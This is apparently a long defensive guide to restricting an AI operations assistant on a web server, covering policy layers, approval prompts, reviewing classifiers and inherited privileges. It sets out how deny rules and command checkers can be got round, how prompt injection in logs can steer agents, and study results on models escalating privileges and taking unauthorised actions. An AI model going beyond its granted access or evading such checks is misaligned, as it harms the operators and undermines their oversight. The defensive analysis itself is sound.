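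Third, the researchers trained small Qwen models against this behaviour, first showing them examples of good choices, then rewarding them for finishing with low-privilege tools and penalising them for escalating early. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss on general tests. The narrow tools in training also failed once and then worked, so part of the gain may come from the models learning to retry. Even if the full gain is real, a rate of 27% is too high to rely on this training where the broad tool can delete data. If the task doesn't need the broad tool, leaving it out reduces the rate to zero.

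### Limits on output, time and hosts

A tool can also limit how much output a single call returns. Red Hat's cap of 10,000 log lines helps keep a huge log from filling the model's context, but a line can be very long, and anyone who sends requests to an nginx server can lengthen the lines in its log. A cap in bytes limits the output regardless of line length. The tool should also mark truncated output as incomplete, or the model may wrongly rule out an error that appears in the missing part.

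MCP Playground, another directory of MCP servers, lists a default time limit of 30 seconds for commands on Red Hat's server, and the KodeKloud and Glama examples use the same figure. That is plenty for `df`, but counting 12.5 million files may take longer. A short limit can also do damage when a command makes changes, because a package installation that stops halfway may leave the system worse off than before. Tools that only read therefore need different limits from tools that make changes. The limit also has to apply on web-3 itself, since closing the SSH connection does not always stop the program running there.

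Each call to a Red Hat service tool goes to one host, so a single mistaken call can't reach several servers. But the model can name a different host in the next call, and Red Hat advertises working on several hosts in one session as a feature. For the nginx request, the assistant could fix the host as web-3 for the whole session and refuse any other name. Red Hat's sample SSH settings also turn off strict host key checking, which weakens the assurance that the machine answering as web-3 is web-3.

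### Separate tools for reading and changing

If reading and making changes use separate tools, as in RHEL Lightspeed's script feature, the tool's name shows whether the user has to approve the call. The programmer decides whether a fixed tool reads or makes changes, whereas the model declares this for each script in a field called `readonly`, and the gatekeeper model checks the declaration.

That field defaults to true when the model first submits a script. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would suggest the opposite. If a missing label meant "changes the system", leaving it out would cause an unnecessary question. With the current default, the gatekeeper has to catch the omission.

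Separate accounts make the division firmer. KodeKloud recommends one Kubernetes account that can only read and another that can modify two named deployments. The permission that lets the second account restart those deployments also allows other changes to them, so the narrow tool remains useful. On web-3, read-only scripts could run under an account with no write access to the log directories, so a deletion mislabelled as read-only would fail with "Permission denied".

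## The policy layer that checks each command

The policy layer reads each proposed command before the shell does, so it can distinguish last month's nginx logs on web-3 from today's, which file permissions don't do. If the model submits a free-form script, the policy layer must first identify the commands in it, and most of its failures start at this step.

### The decision procedure

The procedure below returns one verdict for a whole script.

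```text
decide(script):
    tree = parse(script)
    if parsing failed or the tree contains no command:
        return DENY

    verdicts = empty list
    for each command in the tree, including nested ones:
        if any part of it is unknown until the script runs:
            return DENY
        program = full path of the command on the target host
        if there is no such program:
            return DENY
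        add match(program, arguments) to verdicts
        for each file the command redirects to or from:
            add match_file(file, direction) to verdicts
        for each environment variable the command sets:
            add match_variable(name, value) to verdicts

    return the strictest verdict    (DENY, then ASK, then ALLOW)
```

The parser turns the script into a syntax tree, which shows which words belong to which command. A redirection such as `> file` sends a command's output to a file, so the procedure checks the file as well as the program. It looks up the program's full path because the shell runs the first file it finds with the given name, for example `df`. Each `match` function returns the strictest verdict among the rules that apply, or DENY if no rule applies.

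Suppose the rules for web-3 allow `df`, `nginx -t` (which tests the nginx configuration), and `find` in the log directory if it only lists files. They require approval for `systemctl restart nginx` and for `rm` on named compressed logs. The procedure rejects everything else.

| Proposed script | What the procedure finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `df -h /var/log` | One command, which an allow rule covers | Allow |
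| `nginx -t && systemctl restart nginx` | Two commands; an allow rule covers the test, but the restart needs approval | Ask |
| `rm $(find /var/log/nginx -name '*.gz')` | `find` passes, but `rm` takes its file names from the output of `find`, which does not exist yet | Deny |

The third script may be the right one for web-3. Refusing it adds one step, since the model can run `find` alone, read the names, and propose an `rm` command that lists them. The person who approves the deletion then sees which files will be removed.

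According to Anthropic's documentation of its permission rules, Claude Code instead asks the user when it cannot fully parse a command, and it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. That suits a programmer at the keyboard. On a server at night, it would either stall the repair or ask a tired administrator to judge a command that was too complicated for the parser. An operations assistant should fail closed by refusing the command and letting the model propose a simpler one.

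OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex splits a script into separate commands only if the script is a chain of plain words joined by operators such as `&&`. If the script contains a redirection, a variable, a wildcard or a loop, Codex matches its rules against a single `bash` command with the whole script as an argument. A rule allowing `df` then no longer applies, which is safe, but a rule forbidding `rm` doesn't apply either, so other limits have to catch that case. Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system puts on what a process can read, write or connect to. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes command rules as exceptions for work outside the sandbox.

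When several rules match a command, products differ in which one they apply. Suppose one rule allows every `systemctl` command and another asks before `systemctl restart`. Claude Code and Codex both apply the stricter rule and ask. Docker's permission settings for agents check deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, so the restart needs no approval. An administrator who copies rules from one product to another should first try them on known commands. Codex makes this easy because a rule can include examples that should and should not match, which Codex checks when it loads the file. However, a Codex rule with no stated decision allows the commands it matches.

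### Why matching on text fails

A simpler checker would compare the command's text, or just the program's name, with a list. This breaks down in several ways.

A rule that checks only the start of a line also approves any commands that follow on that line. Splitting the line into separate commands solves this if the checker also examines the commands inside loops and substitutions. Claude Code runs a joined command without asking only if every part is allowed, and it blocks the whole line if any part matches a deny rule.

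The shell also fills in variables, wildcards and the output of substituted commands after the checker has read the text. Even a wildcard can change what a command does, because a matching file name that begins with a hyphen may be treated as an option. For this reason, Claude Code asks before running `find` with an unquoted wildcard, even though it counts `find` as read-only. On web-3, the risk is greatest in a directory where visitors upload files and choose the names.

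Name matching can't enforce file protections on interpreters such as Python, because a script can open a file that the rules otherwise protect. Many ordinary utilities also run a command that they receive as an argument. For example, `timeout` runs a command and stops it after a set time, and `docker exec` runs one in a container. Claude Code strips a fixed list of such wrappers and matches the command inside. For `docker exec` and others not on the list, Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command. `sudo` is also a wrapper and has its own rules file. A model that may both write a file and run it can get around name matching in two steps, each of which looks harmless by itself.

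Some programs that normally only read have options that write. `journalctl` prints logs, but its vacuum options delete old ones. `find` can delete the files it finds or run a program on each of them. A rule should list the permitted options rather than the forbidden ones, because an update may add harmful options that a list of forbidden ones would miss. Environment variables can also change what a program does, so Claude Code lets an allow rule match a command only if every variable set in front of it is on a list of safe variables. Deny rules match regardless of which variables are set.

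Deny rules can also miss commands because there are usually several ways to start the same program. Anthropic writes that a deny rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Such a rule will stop most mistakes and overeager clean-ups, because the model is unlikely to phrase those commands unusually. It offers much less protection against a prompt injection whose author knows the rule.

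The last problem is that the checker and the shell may parse the same text differently. Shells differ in details of quoting and expansion, and over SSH the text goes to whichever shell the account on web-3 uses. If the checker finds one command where that shell finds two, the verdict can be wrong even though every rule is right. A designer can avoid this by sending only the arguments from the parse tree, quoted again for a remote shell, instead of the original text.

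Anthropic's documentation shows how long such gaps take to close, because it gives the versions that added some checks. Claude Code 2.1.257 began checking files that a command reads through a redirection, and 2.1.269 began checking files written by `tee`. Before 2.1.268, a deny rule written through a symbolic link to a directory did not cover the same files under their real path. All three changes came after July 2026, when 2.1.205 was current. These notes don't report any attacks, but they concern common shell features in a widely used product.

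### How people write allow rules

A good checker can't make up for a rule that permits everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had a handwritten allow rule for shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python or Node, which it describes as nearly equivalent.

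Anthropic doesn't make clear whether those two shares refer to all active users or only to those with an allow rule. If they refer to all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits nearly anything. If they refer only to rule writers, about half did, or roughly 24% of all users. Either share is high, though Anthropic had a reason to stress the point because it published the figures in support of replacing manual prompts with a classifier. The behaviour is still easy to understand, because writing a separate rule for every script is a lot of work and a single rule for `python` stops the prompts.

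These users are programmers, and there is no comparable count for server administrators, who face the same temptation with `bash` and `sudo`. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code and restores them when the user switches to another mode. An operations assistant could be stricter and refuse to load an allow rule for a shell, an interpreter or a wrapper unless the rule also specifies what that program may run.

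### Policies that depend on the task

The rules so far are the same for every request, but the assistant needs permission to restart nginx only when someone has asked for a repair. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a policy for each task, and ordinary code checks every tool call against it. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. A rule for web-3 might allow `restart_service` only if the name is `nginx`. Progent applies forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule covers. By default, it also returns the reason to the agent so that the agent can try something else.

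The model drafts the first policy from the user's request, before it reads any untrusted text. It may then propose changes as the agent gathers information. If the current policy already allows every tool call that the new one would allow, Progent applies the change at once. Otherwise, the change needs approval. Progent compares the two policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink, even if malicious text in a log influences the model's proposals.

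On web-3, the first policy might allow only tools that read the disk and the logs. When the model finds that old logs are filling the disk, it proposes adding a deletion to the policy, and the administrator decides whether to allow it. This approach suits requests whose required rights change partway through.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that tracks where information came from. SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every program. Its policy language is modeled on SELinux, the mandatory access control system that RHEL uses. Every tool has labels for what it acts on (local, external or physical), whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trustworthy or private. SEAgent records each tool call and result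 as an arrow in a graph and looks for forbidden paths. One policy denies any path from a tool that returns unverified external text to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity.

Both teams tested their systems on benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the data an agent reads.

| System | Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
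| Progent, first policy only | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| Progent with updates | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent with updates | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0% |
| SEAgent | InjecAgent, extended | 7% to 80%, depending on the attack | 0% |

In Progent's runs, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the policy to imitate a careless user. The results therefore show how well GPT-4o, now an old model, drafts policies, but don't test the guarantee the solver provides. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so there was little to review. The share would probably be higher in server repair, where a diagnosis often ends with a request for a new permission.

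A simpler defence had a model choose the tools for each task and remove the others, without setting any conditions on arguments. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and let the agent finish fewer legitimate tasks, because it could only block or allow a tool entirely.

AgentDojo's tasks involve banking, travel, office work and Slack messages, and its tools take separate arguments such as a recipient or an amount. Progent would work similarly with fixed tools on web-3. With a free-form script, the only argument that matters is the script itself, so Progent would have to match it with a text pattern, which brings back all the problems of text matching. To use Progent with scripts, a designer would have to parse them first and pass it the individual commands.

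SEAgent's 0% has a different caveat, which is that Ji and colleagues measured its protection on AgentDojo and InjecAgent but its usefulness on other benchmarks. On one of these, API-Bank, it raised two false alarms, both in tasks with three or more tools (5.13% of those tasks). Both times, the agent had used a Wikipedia tool and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent such alarms, but it would also remove the protection against content from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit.

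The nginx log poses a worse version of the same problem. If the administrator labels the log tool as a source of unverified external text, the policy denies every repair that follows from reading the log. If the tool is labeled as local, that policy doesn't apply, and SEAgent allows any action no policy covers. The workable choice for web-3 is to change the policy's action from deny to ask, which SEAgent supports. The administrator would then see both the repair and the path that led to it.

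### Who writes the policy

Both systems enforce a policy reliably, but somebody still has to write a correct one. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* lists writing correct policies as an open problem. Christodorescu and colleagues note that one safe way to change a policy after the agent has read untrusted text is to clear the model's context and draft a new policy from the user's words. On web-3, clearing the context would also erase the diagnosis.

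*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's updates still rely on a model to filter out malicious instructions, although an attacker has to get past two separate prompts. This is a fair criticism of the runs with automatic approval. If a person has to approve expansions, a misled model can only request new rights. But it can still do harm by removing rights. Suppose the policy allows the assistant to install any package, and text in the log leads the model to restrict this to one package chosen by a stranger. The solver accepts the change because the new policy allows less than the old one.

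A policy can also be wrong because nobody knows exactly which rights a task needs. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find out for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. Its tool removes one action, repeats the task, and checks whether the agent still achieves the user's goal. An action such as sending data out or running a command counts as over-privileged if the request did not authorise it or the task succeeds without it. By this definition, 6,590 of 68,312 published skills were over-privileged for at least one request. When the researchers made such actions available only for requests that call for them, the number of over-privileged actions in their test fell by 88.56%, and the agents still completed every task.

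An administrator can use the same method on a test copy of web-3 by removing one rule, repeating the repair and checking whether nginx starts. This finds rules that a particular repair doesn't need, but repairing another fault might require them. The administrator still has to decide how much inconvenience to accept when a rare fault occurs.

It seems best for the administrator to write fixed outer limits, such as which directories and services the assistant may ever change, and for a model to draft a narrower policy for each request. Progent supports this with fixed policies that take precedence, so a task policy can't permit a call that a fixed policy forbids. However, a call that a fixed policy allows also skips the task policy, so the fixed list of allowed calls should be short and contain only calls that are harmless in every task.

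### Keeping the policy out of the assistant's reach

These limits offer no protection if the assistant can edit them. Christodorescu and colleagues list 11 published attacks on agents, including one that led to arbitrary command execution in Amp, a programming assistant. They class the Amp attack partly as a failure of tamper resistance, meaning that an attacker could influence a component the system's security depends on.

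Codex stores a user's rules in a file in their home directory and adds to it when the user permanently allows a command. A process running under the same account can normally write to that directory unless a sandbox prevents it. Claude Code gives its settings directory special protection, but a mode that skips permission prompts also skips them for that directory. Both products let an organisation impose rules that users can't loosen. Claude Code applies a downloaded project's deny rules immediately but ignores the project's allow rules until the user says they trust the folder.

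The policy file and the checker should belong to an account that the assistant can't use. The assistant's account needs no write permission on the file, its directory or the checker program. If the checker runs on a separate management server, a command run on web-3 can't reach it, unless the assistant is also allowed to repair the management server.

The same protection has to cover files that change what an approved command does. If the assistant can edit the file that defines the nginx service, an approved `systemctl restart nginx` will start whatever program the file specifies. Shell start-up files and the directories where the shell looks for programs raise the same problem.

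An instruction in the prompt can't replace the policy layer, as Crane concluded after the PocketOS deletion. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions affect what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code allows. They are still useful because a model given the rules will propose fewer commands that the policy layer has to refuse. To check whether an assistant has a policy layer, a tester can bypass the model and directly submit a harmless command that the rules forbid, which will run if the rule exists only in the prompt.

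## Approval by people and by reviewing models

When the policy layer's verdict is "ask", the repair on web-3 waits for a decision to allow or refuse the command. The administrator usually makes that decision, but a reviewing model, a second model that judges a proposed command before it runs, can also make it. In tests so far, people who answered many such questions stopped few dangerous commands. Reviewing models stopped more, but the number varied greatly between tests.

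### What an approval prompt should show

Suppose the assistant finds that old compressed logs fill the disk on web-3 and proposes deleting them. A prompt such as "Free disk space by removing old logs. Allow?" gives only the model's description of its own command, so the administrator has nothing to check it against. A better prompt would contain the following:

| Item | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
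| Exact script | `rm` with the full names of 12 files | The text that will run |
| Host and account | web-3, as root | The connection settings |
| What it affects | 12 files, 31 GB in total, on a local disk | Code that looks up the files |
| Way back | None after deletion; last backup at 02:00 | A fixed rule for `rm` and the backup system |
| Purpose | "Old logs fill the disk and stop nginx" | The model, marked as its claim |

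The model supplies only the purpose, because a model that has misjudged a command will probably misdescribe it too. The third row is the most likely to change the administrator's mind. If it showed that the log directory is a network share that two other servers write to, the administrator would see the mistake before approving the command.

The prompt should also show the whole script, including characters that a screen normally hides, and count silence as a refusal.

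### Tying the approval to the script that runs

An approval is useless if the assistant then runs something else. This can happen without an attacker, for example if the model revises its script while the administrator is still reading the old version. *Approval Laundering* (2026), which classifies such defects in programming agents, points out that even a perfect reviewer doesn't guarantee that the surrounding program rechecks the action against the decision before running it.

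The server should keep a record of the approved script, or of its cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if any character of the script changes. The record should also contain the host, the account, the interpreter and an expiry time, and be valid for one run. Just before the run, the server checks the request against the record and refuses it if anything differs or the record has expired.

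A script can do something different from what the administrator approved even if its text hasn't changed. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes old build files and recompiles the program. A separate file, the Makefile, determines what the `clean` step deletes. In one of the paper's two workspaces, `clean` deletes only build files, and in the other it deletes the source code and its history.

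On web-3, a wildcard approved just before midnight can match different files after the nightly log rotation. Some systems number their old logs and rename them every night, so even an exact file name can refer to a different file after rotation. A short expiry time on the approval reduces this risk. The server can also record each file's size and modification time and check them again before deleting it.

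### Red Hat's guarded execution

Once the gatekeeper, a reviewing model, has passed a script, Red Hat's server issues a token that ties the approval to that script. RHEL Lightspeed lists five checks that the gatekeeper makes: whether the script matches its description, is read-only if labelled so, follows the policy, is simple and written in an expected way, and is free of malicious code and new security holes. The policy currently has two rules, both fixed in the code. The script may get software only from repositories already configured on the machine, and it may download nothing else from the internet.

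Red Hat explains that the gatekeeper returns a status such as OK, POLICY or DANGEROUS, with feedback that helps the model correct the script. For a script that changes the system, the call that asks the user for approval includes the token and repeats the script, the description and the read-only label. RHEL Lightspeed requires these three to match what the model submitted for checking. The call probably repeats them because some chat applications show the user only the call's contents.

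The tools also accept a host name, but the documentation doesn't say whether the token works only on the host named during checking. A tester can find out by having a harmless script checked for one test machine and then trying to run it on another with the same token.

The human check can't catch a deletion that the gatekeeper has wrongly accepted as read-only, because the server never asks about it.

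The gatekeeper checks the script against its description and the policy, but not against the administrator's request. If a script deletes last month's database backups and its description says so, the two match, even though nobody asked for the deletion. The gatekeeper might still judge the script dangerous. If it doesn't, only the administrator can notice that deleting backups has nothing to do with nginx.

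In chat applications without Red Hat's own approval window, human approval also depends on a setting in the application. RHEL Lightspeed warns users not to set the confirmation tool to "Always Allow", because they would then no longer be asked to approve. A server that enforced the confirmation itself would be safer.

It is unclear how well the gatekeeper works. RHEL Lightspeed lists three models it has tested for the job, Claude Opus 4.6 and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the score column contains only question marks. Administrators can run the evaluation suite included with the source code, and RHEL Lightspeed recommends doing so for any other model.

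### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who answer many prompts to stop reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because nearly all proposed commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them.

Users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read the plans more carefully. Some surely reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous, but they must still have read it. Many users also avoid permission prompts, either by setting the broad allow rules described earlier or by turning the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

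If only changes need approval, server repair produces fewer approval prompts than programming, though still more than one might expect. In a Red Hat training exercise, the web server httpd won't start because someone typed "LListen" instead of "Listen" in its configuration. The user approves a script that corrects the typo. A second prompt may appear for a script that both corrects the typo and restarts the service, and the instructions warn that more may follow. A user who has just read the first script will be tempted to skim the second.

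The server can also request approval before running every script, including read-only ones. RHEL Lightspeed advises against this, so that users can concentrate on the riskier approvals.

### Anthropic's test with planted commands

The largest test of approval by people comes from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about auto mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

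The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier, the reviewing model in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers also became less attentive as they worked, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

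| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had to pass both checks, 110 dangerous ones would still have run, a miss rate of 10.4%. The classifier alone missed 116 (11.0%), so adding a human check would have stopped only six more. The human check alone missed 86.4%.

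The two checks also tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the errors were unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6. Multiplying the two miss rates therefore underestimates what gets past both checks.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result and doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same test. This omission matters because a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%. The comparison is also weak evidence about careful reviewers, since the testers had little reason to be careful.

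### Testers and administrators

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they lost nothing if a command destroyed it. An administrator who approves the wrong deletion on web-3 may spend the weekend restoring backups. An administrator also knows the machine and may remember that the log directory is a network share. Both differences suggest that administrators would catch more than 13.6%.

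Other differences, however, suggest that people approving commands in practice may miss more dangerous ones than the testers did. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. On web-3, the dangerous command may be an ordinary `rm` with one wrong file name, and an alert may have woken the person reading it at three in the morning.

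The number of prompts also matters. An assistant that asks only about changes might produce two to five prompts per repair, so the rate from early in a session is the better comparison. Even at that rate, about five out of six dangerous commands got through. Administrators probably do better, but a company should test that before relying on it. It can do so by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands in its own approval prompts.

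Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work.

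### How the classifier decides

Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter, in which a model answers with a single token (the unit in which a model produces text) and is instructed to block when in doubt. The command runs if the filter allows it. Otherwise, the same model receives the same input with an instruction to reason step by step, and its second answer determines whether the command runs. Most commands pass the first stage and skip the slower reasoning.

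The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by stating that the user has already agreed. It also removes tool output because a stranger's instructions would appear there. On web-3, the classifier would get the administrator's request and the proposed `rm` but not the nginx log.

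Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and tool output made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that the user had plainly requested.

Without tool output, the classifier can't determine whether the file names in an `rm` command came from a search of the disk or the model made them up, or whether a directory is shared. By August, Anthropic had begun giving the classifier selected facts, such as a git repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work. An operations assistant could do the same before a deletion by having ordinary code report who owns the files, whether they are on a network share, and whether a running program has them open.

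Under its instructions, the classifier treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. The administrator's "find out why and fix it" therefore hardly authorises any particular deletion. A strict reading of that request would block the repair, while a loose one would permit whatever the model considers a fix.

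In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, perhaps because of an earlier approval for something similar. Anthropic writes that it found no change to the instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

When the classifier blocks a command, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process.

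### One month of commands

In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed about nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%), but the sample is small, so the true rate could be well above or below 17%. An employee had refused each of these actions during a session, or someone had flagged it afterwards.

Suppose an operations assistant proposes 10,000 commands in a month and 10 of them are dangerous. The table applies Anthropic's rates to that month.

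| | Harmless commands blocked | Dangerous commands that run |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 849 | 0.7 |
| Both stages | 40 | 1.7 |

The rates for harmless and dangerous commands come from different datasets, and both cover work inside Anthropic rather than server repair, so this is only an illustration. In it, the second stage avoids about 800 unnecessary blocks a month and lets one more dangerous command run. That is a good trade for a programmer whose files are under version control, but on a database server, one extra dangerous command a month could do far more harm than 800 interruptions.

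It seems more practical for an administrator to review only the few kinds of command that nobody can undo than to review everything the first stage flags. Reviewing everything would mean nearly 30 questions a day, almost all about harmless commands, which would bring back approval fatigue.

With both stages, the classifier would block about 48 commands a month, only 8 of them correctly. Because most of the blocks would be false alarms, anyone who reads the list of blocked commands may start to ignore it.

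### Ambiguous requests

The classifier did much worse in an independent test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, scope or risk often was not, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each request had a fixed list of targets the user had authorised, with similar targets beside them that the agent had to leave alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in auto mode, in containers with simulated command-line tools, and attempted 253 actions that changed something.

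| Task | Unauthorised actions | Of these, missed | Authorised actions | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel cluster jobs | 32 | 17 | 57 | 6 |
| Delete stored files | 84 | 78 | 4 | 1 |
| Delete git branches | 22 | 17 | 10 | 2 |
| Restart services | 4 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| Total | 142 | 115 | 111 | 22 |

Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier to review actions, let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%). The classifier received 91 of the 142 and missed 64 of those (70.3%). The other 51 went through without reaching it. Claude Code allows file edits inside the project directory without sending them to the classifier, on the grounds that version control can undo them. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file in which the simulated system kept its records.

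The 81% miss rate partly reflects the test set-up. On a real cluster, editing a text file in the project directory would not normally cancel a job. Such an edit can do comparable harm where files define server configuration and another program applies them automatically. The task of deleting stored files also accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the miss rate is 64%. The 70.3% figure is the fairer measure of the classifier, though it comes from a single run of each request with one model in April 2026. Another Claude model graded the actions, and a person who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 44.

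Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their requests may be closer to those an operations assistant receives. Administrators say "restart the unhealthy service" and expect the assistant to work out which one they mean. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) calls such underspecified instructions common in operations work, and it found that agents built on different models repeatedly went beyond what the user had intended. At a miss rate of 70.3%, about seven of the ten dangerous commands in the month above would run.

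In the restart row, the classifier also made the opposite error, blocking 13 of 40 authorised restarts, although that count is inflated because some were repeated attempts at the same restart. Even so, the share of restart requests that the agent completed safely rose from 43.8% without the classifier to 59.4% with it, while the share across all four tasks rose only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

The simplest remedy is to clear up the ambiguity before the classifier has to judge it. If the assistant asks "Do you mean the nginx service on web-3?" and records the answer as a user message, any reviewer can compare the command with that answer.

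### Effects that the text does not show

A reviewer that reads only the command cannot tell whether the Makefile it runs is harmless or destructive. Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in a container with no network access and records which files it reads and changes. A reviewing model then gets a short report of this activity. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves and restores the container's earlier state if it refuses.

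The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asked the agent to run also destroyed a protected file. Each task had a counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool. In Claude Code, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with auto mode's classifier and 6.9% when Caper replaced it. The comparison is fair because both the classifier and Caper ran on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but for that reason the figures don't describe Anthropic's product as sold.

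Caper's reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report of effects and only 1.0% with it, so stricter instructions would not have been enough.

A trial run on a copy of web-3 could show that a script deletes 12 old logs and nothing else. It would show less about the effects of `systemctl restart nginx`, since the copy has no visitors to disconnect. The tests also did not include an attacker who knew about the trial run and wrote a tool that is harmless the first time it runs.

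### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI's Codex has a comparable feature called Auto-review, in which Codex sends the planned action and recent context to a second agent (OpenAI, 2026, *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*). This agent can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough.

The main difference from auto mode is that auto-review judges only requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tests would have happened inside the sandbox, without review. The difference is smaller on web-3, because restarting a service or deleting system logs would normally require leaving the sandbox.

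In August 2026, Anthropic published an evaluation it had commissioned, in which 5.83% of prompt injections succeeded against Codex with Auto-review and none succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode. The result is little evidence of how well Anthropic's classifier works, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's models with permission prompts switched off, so most of the resistance must have come from the models themselves. OpenAI has since changed Auto-review. Willison (2026), a programmer who has long warned about prompt injection, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

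### Approving changes to a production server

Anthropic doesn't recommend relying on auto mode for work like the repair on web-3. In March it wrote that the classifier is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it advised users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Yet according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. An administrator who opens Claude Code on a server therefore has to change the mode first to follow this advice.

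The advice is compatible with a study in which people caught one dangerous command in seven, because those people were answering a stream of small questions. Careful review is more realistic when there are few. The assistant could diagnose the fault on web-3 through a read-only account, without asking for approval. It would then present the whole repair as one plan with the exact commands, for example to delete 12 named files, test the nginx configuration and restart nginx. A reviewing model would check the plan first, and the administrator would approve it once.

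The server would apply that approval only to the specific commands in the plan. If the configuration test fails and the model proposes editing a file instead, it has to ask again. If nobody is there to answer at night, the assistant should stop and leave nginx down until morning. That could be expensive for a shop that sells around the clock, so its owner may prefer to approve one narrow repair in advance, such as deleting compressed nginx logs older than 30 days.

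## Privileges inherited from the invoking user

An administrator who approves `systemctl restart nginx` approves one action, but the command runs with every right of the account that starts it. The extra rights go unused when the command is correct, but if the model has made a mistake that both the policy layer and the administrator missed, they determine how much damage the mistake can do.

### What a command receives when it starts

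When a Unix program starts another program, the kernel first copies the running process, and the copy, called the child, then loads the new program. The child keeps its parent's user ID and group IDs. The main exception is a program such as sudo, whose file has a setuid bit that makes it run with the rights of the file's owner.

The child also gets a copy of the parent's environment variables, unless the parent supplies different ones. Many programs read passwords and API keys from these variables, so even a harmless `df` may start with copies of those secrets. Files and network connections that the parent has open stay open in the child unless the parent has marked them for closing. The kernel checks permissions when a process opens a file, so a child can read an inherited open file that it lacks permission to open itself.

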